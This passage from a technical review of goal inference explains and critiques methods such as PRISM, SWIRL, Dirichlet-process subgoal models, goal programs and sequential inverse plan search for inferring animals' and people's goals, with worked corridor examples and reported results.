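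Training pushes the network in this direction. After one step right, the correct probability of the library is 0.881. If the network already outputs 0.881, the expectation step counts the same action again and gives 0.982. The next round trains the network to output 0.982, and the expectation step then gives 0.998. The maximisation step also makes the policies more extreme, so the model could eventually score almost perfectly on an agent that tosses a coin.

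SWIRL avoids this problem because Ke and colleagues calculate its score from the forward pass of the forward-backward algorithm, where the goal probabilities for each step depend only on earlier steps. If Sheng and colleagues scored the two methods in these different ways, the gap between −0.65 and −0.73 is not evidence that PRISM predicts mouse behaviour better.

It is hard to say how much the current action helped. In the maze experiment, Sheng and colleagues penalised the network for changing its weights quickly, which would limit this help. They used no such penalty in an experiment with recordings of people remotely operating a robot arm. The arm had 32 possible actions, and the score rose from −2.52 with one goal to −0.82 with six, with no sign of levelling off. A network that assigns each action to a goal after receiving that action would produce this pattern, but so might a task with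 many phases.

Sheng and colleagues also tried a version in which the goal depends on the previous goal and the previous observation. They report that its log-likelihood was comparable, without giving figures, and that its reward maps were harder to interpret. If they scored it by proper prediction, the comparable log-likelihood would suggest that PRISM's performance depends little on information about the current action. The direct test would be to give the network only the mouse's current location and the observations up to the previous step, then score the same trajectories again.

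### Goals that are independent from step to step

PRISM's expectation step is cheap because it treats the goals at different steps as independent once the observations are known:

P(g₁, …, gₙ | path) = Πₜ P(gₜ | path)

The network's memory includes past places and actions, but not the agent's past goals. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start to choose between two places that lie beyond the same passage, and then keeps its choice. At each of the three steps along the passage, the correct probability for each goal is 0.5. PRISM's formula then gives a probability of only 0.25 that the agent had the same goal at all three steps, whereas a Markov chain with a switching probability of zero would give the correct value of 1.

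So PRISM can estimate the goal at a given step and still be wrong about how long goals last. HIQL's table of probabilities includes the chance of switching goals, but PRISM has no equivalent. Its penalties on quick changes make its output smoother, but Sheng and colleagues say the penalties are not a probabilistic prior over sequences of goals.

Unlike smoothing, the recurrent version can't revise its estimate for an earlier step. Its network only runs forwards, so in the corridor a second step left wouldn't change its estimate for the first.

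### A gridworld with a known rule

Nobody knows the true goals of the mice, so researchers also test these methods on simulated agents. Sheng and colleagues built one that gets frustrated. It moves around a grid five squares wide and five high, and each move succeeds 90% of the time. It starts out for the far corner but may abandon this and head back to the origin. A hidden counter, c, goes up by one whenever the agent runs into a barrier, and the agent then switches goals with probability

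min{0.15c, 0.9}

The agent has a 15% chance of switching goals at the first barrier, 30% at the second, and 90% at the sixth. The barrier count resets after every switch. Position and current goal are not enough to predict a switch, because two agents at the same barrier with the same goal may have different counts. HIQL has to average over these cases, while a recurrent network could learn to count barriers.

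The researchers generated 1,024 trajectories and compared PRISM with HIQL and three methods that assume a single constant reward. PRISM had the highest held-out log-likelihood, with HIQL close behind. The network again received the current action, so its score has the same weakness as in the maze.

A second measure, the expected value difference, avoids this weakness by using the true rewards. It measures how much less an agent would gain by acting on the learned rewards than by acting on the true ones, so a smaller value is better.

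| Method | Heading for the far corner | Heading back to the origin |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
| HIQL | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| Best single-reward method | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |

Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM did best under both goals, but in their results a single reward function did better for the far corner. This is probably because agents spend much of their time heading there, so a single reward function fitted to all the behaviour mostly describes that goal. For the far corner, PRISM's lead over HIQL is well within the spread of either method's results. For the origin, the lead is 0.52, slightly more than either spread, which is a modest gain given that the switching rule was designed to be one a Markov chain can't capture.

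In the one trajectory that Sheng and colleagues plot, PRISM's probability of the second goal rises with the hidden counter and jumps after repeated barriers. This suggests that the network had learned to count, but one example can't establish it. They left SWIRL out of this test. SWIRL can't count barriers over a long path, but it could have learned that switches happen at barriers, so it would have been a stronger baseline than HIQL.

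### How many goals?

In all four methods, the observer must choose the number of goals. Held-out data normally help, because a model with too many goals fits the noise in its training paths and predicts new paths less accurately. In the labyrinth, SWIRL's score stopped improving after four goals. The fourth goal only split exploration into two similar maps, so Ke and colleagues kept three.

PRISM's score continued to improve:

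| Number of goals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out log-likelihood | −0.871 | −0.760 | −0.646 | −0.587 | −0.546 | −0.521 |

The gains shrink but don't stop, and six goals score clearly better than three, though Sheng and colleagues describe a plateau from four goals onwards. They also chose three because the maze has two obvious destinations, leaving exploration as the third goal, and because three goals allow a comparison with SWIRL. Their score can't determine the right number of goals if it rises just because a model has more goals to sort the actions into.

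The earlier methods found two goals in the same thirsty mice. Ashwood and colleagues found water and home, and their exploration map appeared only in a second group, which was not thirsty and had no water port. Zhu and colleagues settled on two goals using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Both teams used about 200 short trajectories, and Ashwood and colleagues chose theirs for their similarity. Wandering may have appeared as a third goal only once researchers used long, unselected recordings. The number of goals found therefore depends on how researchers prepare the data as well as on the animal.

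Zhu and colleagues see an advantage in setting the number of goals by hand, because it lets researchers decide how fine a distinction they care about. Bayesian methods can instead estimate the number from the data. Zhu and colleagues warn that some of these methods create redundant goals and switch rapidly among them, and that a version designed to prevent this takes a lot of computation.

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group trajectories by behaviour before inferring their goals. They train a network to place trajectories with similar movements close together, use an algorithm to find the clusters, and then estimate a reward function for each cluster. The observer doesn't have to set the number of goals, and can add a new kind of behaviour without retraining everything. But each trajectory must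 have a single goal throughout. To use the method on a mouse that switches goals during a recording, the observer would first have to split the recording at each switch, and the times of those switches are among the things the observer wants to infer.

### Naming the goals

The algorithms return numbered reward functions, and the researchers name them afterwards. Two teams gave different names to similar goals in the thirsty mice. Zhu and colleagues call them "thirsty" and "tired", while the other team calls them "water" and "home". "Home" describes where the mouse goes, but "tired" gives a reason that the rewards can't confirm, since they would look the same if the mouse returned to the entrance to feel safer.

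A hidden reward function may not correspond to a goal. Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice that chose between two water spouts. Only one spout worked at a time, and the working spout changed after the mouse had learned which one it was. The method found three "intentions", which the researchers call exploitation, disengagement and exploration. The mice chose correctly 86%, 64% and 56% of the time, respectively. They presumably wanted water throughout, so these are better described as three ways of pursuing one goal. In the robot recordings, PRISM's four "intentions" were approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling, which are mostly stages of a single task.

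Evidence from outside the fitted behaviour can support calling an inferred function a reward. Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to the behaviour of mice in an empty arena. Markowitz and colleagues had recorded these mice's levels of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, for an earlier study. Two of the five reward functions that SWIRL found had correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 with dopamine fluctuations, while the other three ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. This gives some support for treating those two as rewards, and much less for the other three.

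Changing the animal's circumstances is a stronger check. Ashwood and colleagues found that, for mice that were not thirsty and had no water port, the place where the port would have been was worth no more than an average part of the maze. This supports the name "water". To test the name "tired", researchers could let some of the mice rest beforehand and see whether those mice took longer to head for the entrance.

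## Inferring goals that were not listed in advance

The researchers who studied the labyrinth could describe any goal of a mouse as a set of rewards for 127 places, so they didn't need a list of goals. Many human goals don't fit this form. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. Few observers would have thought to list this goal in advance, and a fixed reward for each space can't express it, because a space loses its value once Wild has parked in it.

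### When the true goal is missing

Research on goal recognition usually avoids this problem because, as *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) points out, the standard definition of the task assumes that the list contains a goal that explains the observations. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* still uses such a definition, and Elhadad and colleagues leave goals outside the list to future work.

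Suppose the corridor also has a noticeboard at position 7, which the observer doesn't know about. The agent starts at position 5, walks to the noticeboard, reads it and walks back. After the agent's two steps right, an observer who has listed only the café and the library gives the library a probability of 0.982. If the noticeboard had been on the list, with equal priors for all three goals, it and the library would each have had a probability of 0.495. Bayes' rule divides a probability of 1 among the listed goals, so omitting the noticeboard raises the library's probability.

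*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes the same failure in a robot arm that learns from people who push it. A person may want the arm to carry cups close to the table, but the robot's list of things people care about leaves out distance to the table. Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't help, because the robot assumes that one of its hypotheses is right.

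Their remedy is to infer β, the reliability of the person's choices, together with the goal. If the person seems careless under every goal the robot considers, the list probably lacks the person's actual goal. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues had already used this idea in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), for a small drone flying near a pedestrian. They treat β as a measure of confidence in the model rather than of the person's rationality. When someone heads for a place that isn't in the drone's model, β falls and the predictions of the person's path spread out, so the drone plans more cautiously.

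In the corridor, suppose the observer starts out thinking that β is equally likely to be 1 or 0, where 0 means that the agent steps at random. When the agent reaches the noticeboard, the probability that β is 1 rises to 0.61, because an agent going to the library would also take two steps right. Once the agent has walked back, the probability falls to 0.15. The observer therefore has no warning that a goal may be missing from the list until the path stops resembling a trip to a listed goal. Even then, the observer can't tell from the drop whether the agent has an unlisted goal or is simply careless, or what the unlisted goal might be.

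### When the list can explain anything

The observer could instead list many more goals, including sequences of subgoals. In the corridor, "go to 7, then to 5" fits the trip to the noticeboard perfectly. But if any position can be a subgoal and a sequence can be of any length, every possible path will fit some sequence, with a new subgoal wherever the agent turns round. Each step then counts as a step towards the current subgoal, even if the agent chooses its direction by tossing a coin. The best-fitting sequence also doesn't help predict the next step, since the next subgoal could lie in either direction.

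Bobu and colleagues warn that a missing goal is harder to detect when the robot has a richer list of hypotheses. Each thing the person does may fit some hypothesis fairly well, so the robot mistakes the missing goal for slight noise. It may need to see a lot of behaviour before it finds that no single hypothesis fits all of it.

A rich list is therefore useful only with a prior that makes complicated goals less probable. Suppose each extra subgoal divides the prior by 10, since it could be any of the ten other positions. If an agent walks right and then takes one step left, treating that step as deliberate improves the fit by a factor of 7.39, which is too little to offset the factor of 10 for another subgoal. A second step left raises the improvement to 54.6, which is enough.

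### Sharing subgoals between paths

*Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2016) applies this principle to a series of paths. A worker in a warehouse collects items on the way to a delivery point. Each job has one or more item lists, and the worker follows one of them on each trip. The observer sees the paths and must infer how many lists there are and what is on them. The number of subgoal sequences can grow as the observer sees more paths, unlike in M3, the subgoal model from the 2009 maze experiments, but each sequence has at most three items.

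The prior is a Dirichlet process, which favours reusing lists. For each path, the probabilities of the possible explanations are in proportion to

existing list k: n_k × P(path | list k)

new list: α × Σ_g P₀(g) P(path | g)

Here n_k is the number of other paths that follow list k, α controls how likely the model is to add a new list, and P₀ is the prior over the contents of a new list. The model calculates P(path | g) by splitting the path at each item on the list and applying the Boltzmann rule to each stretch. A path that misses an item on the list has probability zero.

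The search uses Gibbs sampling, which revises a guess one piece at a time. It begins with a separate list for every path. In each round, it assigns each path at random to an existing list or a new one, using the probabilities above, and redraws each list to fit the paths assigned to it. After many rounds, the proportion of rounds in which a list appears approximates its probability.

The experiment's settings show how strong the preference for reuse is. Nine items stood in three rows, and a worker could take at most one from each row, so there were 63 possible lists. Suppose seven of eight paths follow the list [5], and the eighth passes both item 5 and item 8. With α = 0.015 and a uniform P₀, the existing list starts with an advantage of 7 to 0.015/63, or 29,400 to 1, over the new list [5, 8]. If item 8 lay on one of two equally short routes, [5, 8] would fit the eighth path only about twice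 as well as [5], so the model would infer that the worker passed item 8 by coincidence. If the worker went one step out of the way to reach item 8, [5, 8] would fit e²⁴, or about 26 billion, times as well, and the model would add it.

Each extra list is penalised, but a longer list is not, so [5] and [5, 8] are equally probable in advance. Unneeded items drop out because several paths share a list, and if any one of those paths misses item 8, the list cannot be [5, 8].

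Nakahashi and colleagues showed 29 people eight paths for each of 22 jobs and asked them to work out which items were on each job's list. The researchers compared the answers with those of their own model and three others. The Independent model analyses each path separately. The Logical Possibility model scores a list by the share of paths that contain all its items. In the Copy model, workers mean to collect everything they pass.

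| Model | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|
| Dirichlet process | 0.973 |
| Independent | 0.644 |
| Copy | 0.495 |
| Logical Possibility | 0.267 |

Like a list that is too rich, the Copy model fails because it explains every path and infers more lists than necessary. The first two models differ only in whether they share lists, so the gap between them shows the value of sharing. In a second, simulated experiment, the workers had true lists to recover. A helper using the Dirichlet process learned these lists from a few paths and then fetched items for the worker almost as usefully as a helper that already knew them.

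The model still can't infer a goal outside its vocabulary. The observer knows all nine items in advance, so a worker who kept stopping at an unmarked window would look careless. The model also predicts that workers will reuse the most common lists, but Nakahashi and colleagues note that each list's efficiency should affect the choice too.

### Proposing goals and then checking them

If there are hundreds of possible goals, planning for each one after every action takes too long. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) suggest that people think of a few goals that fit the agent's actions so far, then discard any that would make those actions irrational.

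They studied this with a game called Block Words, in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses the word. The prior over goals is based on how often each word occurs in English, flattened so that rare words are not too improbable. A model of letter sequences proposes possible goals by completing the partly built word, much as a phone's autocomplete does.

After each action, the algorithm suggests N new words and gives each one a weight:

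weight(g) = P(g) × P(all actions so far | g) / Q(g | latest state and action)

Q is the probability that the proposal model would suggest the word. Dividing by Q stops a word from gaining probability just because the model suggests it often. If the model suggests "pink" ten times as often as "wink", each suggestion of "wink" gets ten times as much weight, other things being equal. The algorithm also updates the weights of its earlier guesses, then draws N guesses from the whole collection according to their weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapted the algorithm from sequential inverse plan search, a method for inferring goals from a known list.

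In their example, the agent puts "i" on a tower that reads "nk" from top to bottom, and "pink" seems a good guess. The agent then puts "t" on top of "p". A method that only completes words would still suggest "pink", but an agent spelling it would now have to remove the "t" first. With β = 1, a move that adds two steps to the plan is 7.39 times less likely than one that adds none, so "pink" loses weight and will probably drop out.

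The experiment had 16 scenarios, each with blocks that could spell between 145 and 807 words. In some, the obvious completions were irrational, as with "pink". In others, the first moves suggested the wrong word, or the word was uncommon. A hundred people each saw eight scenarios and typed as many guesses as they liked, and they could remove guesses later. The researchers compared these guesses with the algorithm, with exact inference over every possible word, and with the proposals alone. They measured similarity as the overlap between two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

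| Method | Overlap with people | Average probability of the true word | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference over all words | 0.31 | 0.15 | 7.31 |
| Proposals and checking, N = 2 | 0.35 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.08 |
| Proposals alone, N = 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.0004 |

The algorithm was about as accurate as exact inference and 90 times faster. The range in its row comes from two sets of runs, since results with only two guesses vary a lot. The evidence that people think this way is weaker. The differences in overlap are small, and two random halves of the participants had an overlap of 0.44 with each other. The researchers also chose some settings, including N, to match people's guesses, while exact inference has no such settings. The scenarios with irrational completions are more convincing. In those, both people and the full algorithm were much more accurate than the proposals alone,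 which suggests that people check their guesses against the agent's plan.

The problem of the missing goal recurred in one scenario, where the word was "chump" but the blocks at first suggested "jump" or "hump". Most people didn't think of "chump" until the last step, and the algorithm with N = 2 didn't propose it until then either. Exact inference gave it an appreciable probability two steps earlier. Unlike an observer with a fixed list of goals, the algorithm can recover, because it makes new proposals after every action and evaluates each one against the whole path.

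A language model can propose possible goals even when no one has counted how often each goal occurs. *AutoToM* (2025) samples hypotheses about an agent's mental states from a language model, removes the implausible ones and applies Bayesian inference to the rest. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model in a robot that helps someone cook. The system proposes dishes that fit what the person has said and done, scores them, and drops those that no longer fit.

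They ran 967 simulated sessions in which the person was making one of 30 recipes. Without the list of recipes, and without asking questions, the robot's best guess was right 57.5% of the time, and it took 4.9 unnecessary steps per session. A baseline that used only the person's actions was right 49.8% of the time and took 11.8 unnecessary steps. With the list, the robot was right 62.5% of the time and took 1.9 unnecessary steps, so having to think of the goals itself added about three unnecessary steps per session. However, the language model's scores replace both the prior and the planner, so it is hard to tell which assumptions they reflect about how people choose and pursue goals.

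### Goals built from reusable parts

Words and recipes already exist before anyone pursues them, but people also make up goals that nobody has had before. Davidson and colleagues represent such goals as short programs that take a record of behaviour and return a score. In the corridor, one program might be

once(at café), then at-end(at library): 10 points

Replacing "café" with "position 7" makes a new goal out of the same parts. Another program could award a point for each different position visited in the corridor, which is like parking in every space. A small vocabulary can express infinitely many goals in this way.

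To find out what goals people invent, the researchers placed participants in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to make up a game for one player. They collected 98 games and translated each into a program by hand. The games shared many parts. The programs used 126 kinds of expression. The five most common kinds made up 47.5% of all uses, and half of the kinds appeared only once.

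In place of a prior, the model has a fitness function that scores how much a program resembles a human game:

f(g) = Σⱼ θⱼ φⱼ(g)

Each φⱼ is one of 89 features, such as the program's length or whether people had ever done what it requires, and θⱼ is its weight. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024, preprint) learned the weights by making 1,024 damaged copies of each game, replacing a random part in each copy, and then adjusting the weights so that real games scored higher than damaged ones.

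These scores can't be turned into a prior by normalising exp f(g). Every feature lies between 0 and 1, so the score has a minimum, and the sum of exp f(g) over infinitely many programs is infinite. To get a prior, an observer could multiply exp f(g) by the probability that a random generator would produce the program, a probability that falls as programs get longer. Davidson and colleagues suggest using goal programs as a prior for inferring goals, but they didn't build one.

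Their search starts from random programs, not from human games. It uses an archive of 2,000 cells, each for a different type of game, such as one that combines throwing balls with stacking blocks. The algorithm picks a game from the archive, changes part of it or combines it with another, and keeps the result if its cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring game.

A hundred other people rated 30 human games, 30 generated games from the same cells as the human games ("matched") and 30 generated games from cells with no human game ("unmatched"). The table gives the estimated differences in ratings, with standard errors of about 0.3.

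| Rating | Human minus matched | Human minus unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Understandable | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 |

No difference in the first column is statistically significant, while every difference in the second is, except the one for creativity. The model can therefore produce convincing variations on the kinds of games people had made, but human games occupied only 47 of the 2,000 cells, and the model's games in the other cells are less convincing. As a baseline, the researchers generated the same number of programs at random from the grammar, with parts as frequent as in the human games. These scored much lower and filled few of the cells, so matching how often each part occurs isn't enough. When they trained the fitness function without 20 of the human games, the search did about as well, including in the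 cells those games occupied.

None of the work above infers a goal from behaviour. Davidson, Todd and colleagues take a first step towards this in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, using a game in which players launch a ball at bins, boxes and portals. Participants invented 394 goals, such as landing the ball in a basket with a bonus for breaking boxes, and recorded at least six attempts at each. For every goal, the researchers calculated the score of each of the 36,000 possible shots. They assumed that players choose better shots more often, and that a near miss has some of the value of a hit.

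Given the attempts and a list of two to eight goals, the method picked the right goal more often than chance for every list length. If the logarithms in the results are natural, the method gave each shot only about twice the probability that a random choice would, so a single attempt reveals little about the goal. Chance was the only baseline, and although the goals were new, the true one was always on the list. Davidson and colleagues leave building a program from the attempts alone to future work.

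### The agent's inventions and the observer's guesses

In the first two approaches, only the observer comes up with new ideas. In the warehouse, a scheduler chose the workers' lists, so the Dirichlet process describes how an observer should add explanations, not how a worker acquires a new goal. In Block Words, the agent meant to spell "chump" from its first move. The people watching had to think of the word themselves, and the order in which they thought of words depended on their familiarity with English. An observer who assumed the agent thought of the words in the same order would wrongly infer that it had changed its goal from "jump" to "chump".

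Goal programs come closer to showing how an agent chooses its goals, because the data are goals that people invented for themselves. But the model describes the finished games. Its fitness function captures the typical features of human games without explaining why a particular person invented a particular game, and Davidson and colleagues say they are not committed to their particular search algorithm. They also leave out higher-level aims that might guide invention, such as curiosity or learning progress.

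In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) proposes that an agent creates new objectives using a higher-order objective, which depends on features of the agent itself rather than on any outside task. His example is expected prediction error, or roughly how surprised the agent expects to be. An agent that always invents and chooses goals using the same higher-order objective has a fixed decision model, even if it never pursues the same goal twice. An observer who knew that objective could predict something about the agent's next goal before anyone had thought of it.

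To infer such a standard, an observer would need to see several goals invented by the same agent. The bedroom study has only one game per person. In the ball-launching study, each participant invented goals for up to five layouts. Researchers could fit a rule to someone's first four goals and test whether it predicts the fifth, but Davidson and colleagues analysed each goal separately.

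## Telling planning mistakes from changes of goal

The agents described so far plan perfectly and make mistakes only in individual steps. Real agents also make bad plans and follow them for a while before they turn back. Suppose a corridor has a locked study room at position 9 and the key hangs at position 3. An agent that wants to use the room starts at position 5, walks to the door, finds it locked and goes back for the key. The observer sees four steps right and then six steps left, which looks much like a change of goal.

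### Why random missteps are a poor model of failure

Under the Boltzmann rule, each misstep is an independent random error. The best way to the study room from position 5 is to go left for the key, so with β = 1 each step right has a probability of only 0.119, and four in a row have a probability of about 1 in 5,000. But an agent that has forgotten the key takes all four steps deliberately, so after the first one, the other three are to be expected.

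If the café, the library and the study room have equal priors and the goal is constant, the library has a probability of 0.999 after the four steps to the right. After the six steps to the left, the café and the study room each have a probability of 0.495, because the four steps to the right count as accidents under either goal. The calculation does not take into account that the door where the agent turned round was locked.

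The rule also ignores how hard it is to find a good action. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent goes to the orange star in one maze, but to the blue star in a second maze where the path to the orange star is harder to find, although not longer. A Boltzmann-rational agent would be equally likely to choose the orange star in both mazes, because its choice depends only on the true values of its actions.

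People seem to search only a limited distance ahead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people plan less deeply under time pressure and may stop exploring an option once it leads to a large loss. In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024), people tried to solve puzzles by pushing a box to a target, but some puzzles were impossible. People took about 15 steps on average before they recognised that a puzzle was impossible, so most were evidently planning as they went.

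### Sequential inverse plan search

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the agent's plan into the model as a hidden variable alongside its goal. The symbol ~ means "drawn from":

goal: g ~ P(g)

plan: pₜ ~ P(pₜ | sₜ, pₜ₋₁, g)

action: aₜ ~ P(aₜ | sₜ, pₜ)

next state: sₜ₊₁ ~ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

observation: oₜ₊₁ ~ P(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁)

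The agent usually follows its existing plan and makes a new one only when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. For each new plan, it draws a search budget, η, the number of states it will examine before it stops planning. The budget comes from a negative binomial distribution, which makes medium-sized searches the most common and very long ones rare. In the main tests, the average budget was 38 states.

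The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard planning algorithm. It ranks each state by the cost of getting there plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance, f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g), and picks the next state to examine with probability

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) / γ)

where a larger γ makes the search more random. If the budget runs out before the search reaches the goal, the agent adopts the path to the last state it examined.

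In the corridor, suppose h is the distance to the study-room door, ignoring the lock. With a budget of five and almost no noise, the search examines positions 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the agent sets off for the door. Finding the complete plan, including the detour for the key, takes a budget of about fourteen. A single small search therefore produces all four steps right, so they aren't separate accidental moves.

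To infer the goal exactly, an observer would have to add up the probabilities of every series of partial plans the agent might have made. Sequential inverse plan search (SIPS) approximates this with a limited set of hypotheses, or "particles", each consisting of a goal and a plan. At first, the algorithm draws the goals from the prior and gives every hypothesis the same weight. After each observation, it moves each hypothesis forward one step and multiplies its weight by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis. It extends a hypothetical plan only when it runs out, so most updates need little new planning.

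When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the algorithm copies the likely ones and drops the unlikely ones. It can then "rejuvenate" the set, either by trying a goal close to the agent's latest position or by replanning from about the point where a hypothesis diverged from the real path. This can bring back a goal that it dropped too early. The observer's guess about the goal then changes, but the agent's goal in the model stays constant.

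### Accuracy and run time

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL, which solves an MDP for every goal in advance and uses the Boltzmann likelihood. Most of their problems had too many states to solve completely. One version of Bayesian IRL therefore trained on randomly sampled states, while an "oracle" version trained in advance on states from the test paths. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path, and its average computing time per step.

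| Problem | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Oracle Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 0.67 (2.6 s) | 0.92 (0.16 s) | 0.86 (0.12 s) |
| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 0.74 (0.86 s) | 0.33 (154 s) | 0.80 (7.0 s) |
| Block Words (5 goals) | 0.91 (4.2 s) | 0.56 (64 s) | 0.96 (2.1 s) |
| Network intrusion (20 goals) | 0.87 (28 s) | 0.05 (1,069 s) | 1.00 (6.0 s) |

SIPS did much better than ordinary Bayesian IRL on the three larger problems, mainly because Bayesian IRL had not found good policies for them. On two of them, Bayesian IRL did no better than chance. The oracle, which used the same Boltzmann likelihood with better policies, was more accurate than SIPS on all four problems at this point in the path. After only a quarter of the path, however, SIPS did better than the oracle on every problem except network intrusion.

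The times are not strictly comparable, because the researchers ran the methods in different programming languages and on different computers. The number of states examined is a fairer measure. For the gems, SIPS examined about 2,100 states and ordinary Bayesian IRL about 250,000.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a method that plans again for every goal after each action. It was generally the most accurate, but it took up to 30 times as much computation per step as SIPS.

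SIPS had its clearest advantage when an agent's mistake put its goal permanently out of reach. In one example, an agent wants a blue gem behind two locked doors and uses its only key on the first door, when it should have collected two more keys first. SIPS identifies the blue gem as the goal. Oracle Bayesian IRL rates the red gem as most likely, and its probabilities stop changing once the agent can no longer reach any gem. The method that replans after each action returns to equal probabilities for all goals, because it assumes that every goal is still achievable. Few of the test problems allowed irreversible failures, so the average scores hardly reflect this difference.

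The tests also favoured SIPS because the researchers generated the imperfect paths with the same agent model that SIPS uses. On paths from five people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time for the gems and 73% for Block Words. Accuracy in Block Words fell to 43% when simulated agents used a much cruder estimate of distance than the one in SIPS's agent model.

### Mistakes in goals and actions

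In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), Alanqary, Lin and colleagues add two kinds of mistake to SIPS. With a small probability, the agent takes a random action instead of the planned one. It may also become confused about its goal, as when someone who wants to spell "pear" starts stacking the letters of "paer". The agent has an original goal, g₀, and a current goal, gₜ, which changes according to P(gₜ | gₜ₋₁, g₀):

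with probability 1 − ε: gₜ = gₜ₋₁

with probability ε: gₜ = a corrupted version of g₀ if gₜ₋₁ = g₀, and otherwise gₜ = g₀

In the switching model from the maze experiments, an agent that changes its goal has no tie to the old one. Here, by contrast, the current goal can drift only to something similar, and the agent then returns to its original goal, g₀. The observer infers g₀, so "paer" counts as evidence for "pear". Because g₀ never changes, this model cannot represent a real change of mind.

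The rule is also a crude model of how often people get confused. With the best-fitting value for Block Words, ε = 0.2, a confusion lasts five steps on average, and after many steps the agent is as likely to have the corrupted word in mind as the right one. These confusions affect behaviour less than their frequency suggests, because the current goal affects the agent only when it makes a new plan.

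Alanqary and colleagues tested the model against people's judgements of 16 paths in each of two settings. In the first, 18 people judged which of three gems an agent wanted. Without goal confusion, the model's inferences correlated with their average judgements at 0.87. In one path, the agent wastes a key it will need later. People recognised its goal as soon as it unlocked the first door, even though it could no longer succeed. The Boltzmann model's inference shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

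In the second setting, 27 people judged which of five words an agent was spelling, and the full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.86 with their judgements. When the agent spelled "paer", people inferred "pear", but the Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach.

The Boltzmann model did as well or slightly better on some other paths. It matched people well on isolated wrong actions and, in Block Words, on planning mistakes too, probably because the agents there had to undo only one or two moves. An observer therefore needs a model of planning mainly for long detours and irreversible failures. In Alanqary and colleagues' example, someone who leaves home without their keys seems to have made a slip if they turn back after one step, but a bad plan if they turn back at the bus stop.

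Zhang and colleagues found further evidence that people allow for bad plans. When someone pushed the box towards an impossible target, observers' average confidence in the possible target fell from 0.56 to 0.24. A likelihood based on an agent that plans as it goes matched the judgements of 95 people much better than one based on complete planning. But the researchers had designed many of the puzzles so that complete planning would fit both targets equally, which put the second likelihood at a disadvantage.

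Thinking time also affected some judgements. Observers gave an easy target 0.86 after a short pause and 0.75 after a long one. But including time did not improve the fit across all the puzzles. In the corridor, a pause at the locked door would also do little to distinguish a planning mistake from a change of goal, since an agent may stop to think both when it replans and when it reconsiders its goal.

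### What later work changed

Later models also limit the agent's search, but in a different way. In their 2024 work on Block Words, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replaced the random partial plans with a policy that the agent improves at each step by a search of fixed size. The agent then chooses its action by the Boltzmann rule, using the costs estimated by its search instead of the true costs. Because this search is not random, the observer can simulate it once for each goal instead of sampling many possible plans. Ying and colleagues also apply the Boltzmann rule to estimated plan costs. Both models therefore keep the rule, and their main change is to drop the assumption that the agent knows the true value of every action.

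SIPS assumes a distribution of search budgets, whereas Jacob and colleagues estimate a budget for each agent or group of agents, together with the rewards. They use "anytime" algorithms, which give a usable answer whenever they stop. A single search to depth 20 therefore also gives the answers for depths 1 to 19, so the observer can compare all these budgets with little more computation than the largest one requires.

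They tested this on five simulated maze agents that searched to depths between 1 and 20. The method recovered the depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, but these agents followed the method's assumptions exactly. In human chess, Jacob and colleagues predicted about 44.2% of moves, only slightly more than the 43.6–43.8% for a rival model that also used search. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players and slower games, which suggests that the budgets reflect how much people think.

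How far ahead an agent plans may also vary from moment to moment. Kim and colleagues trained several policies with the same reward function but different planning depths, then learned how to mix them in each state. This raised the accuracy of predicting people's actions from 0.549 to 0.647 in a road-crossing game and from 0.629 to 0.718 in a driving game. An observer who assumed a constant planning depth could mistake a change in depth for a change in what the person wanted.

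*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) models limited rationality in robot tasks at two levels, the choice of a plan and the movements that carry it out. It represents goals as programs.

### Choosing what to fix

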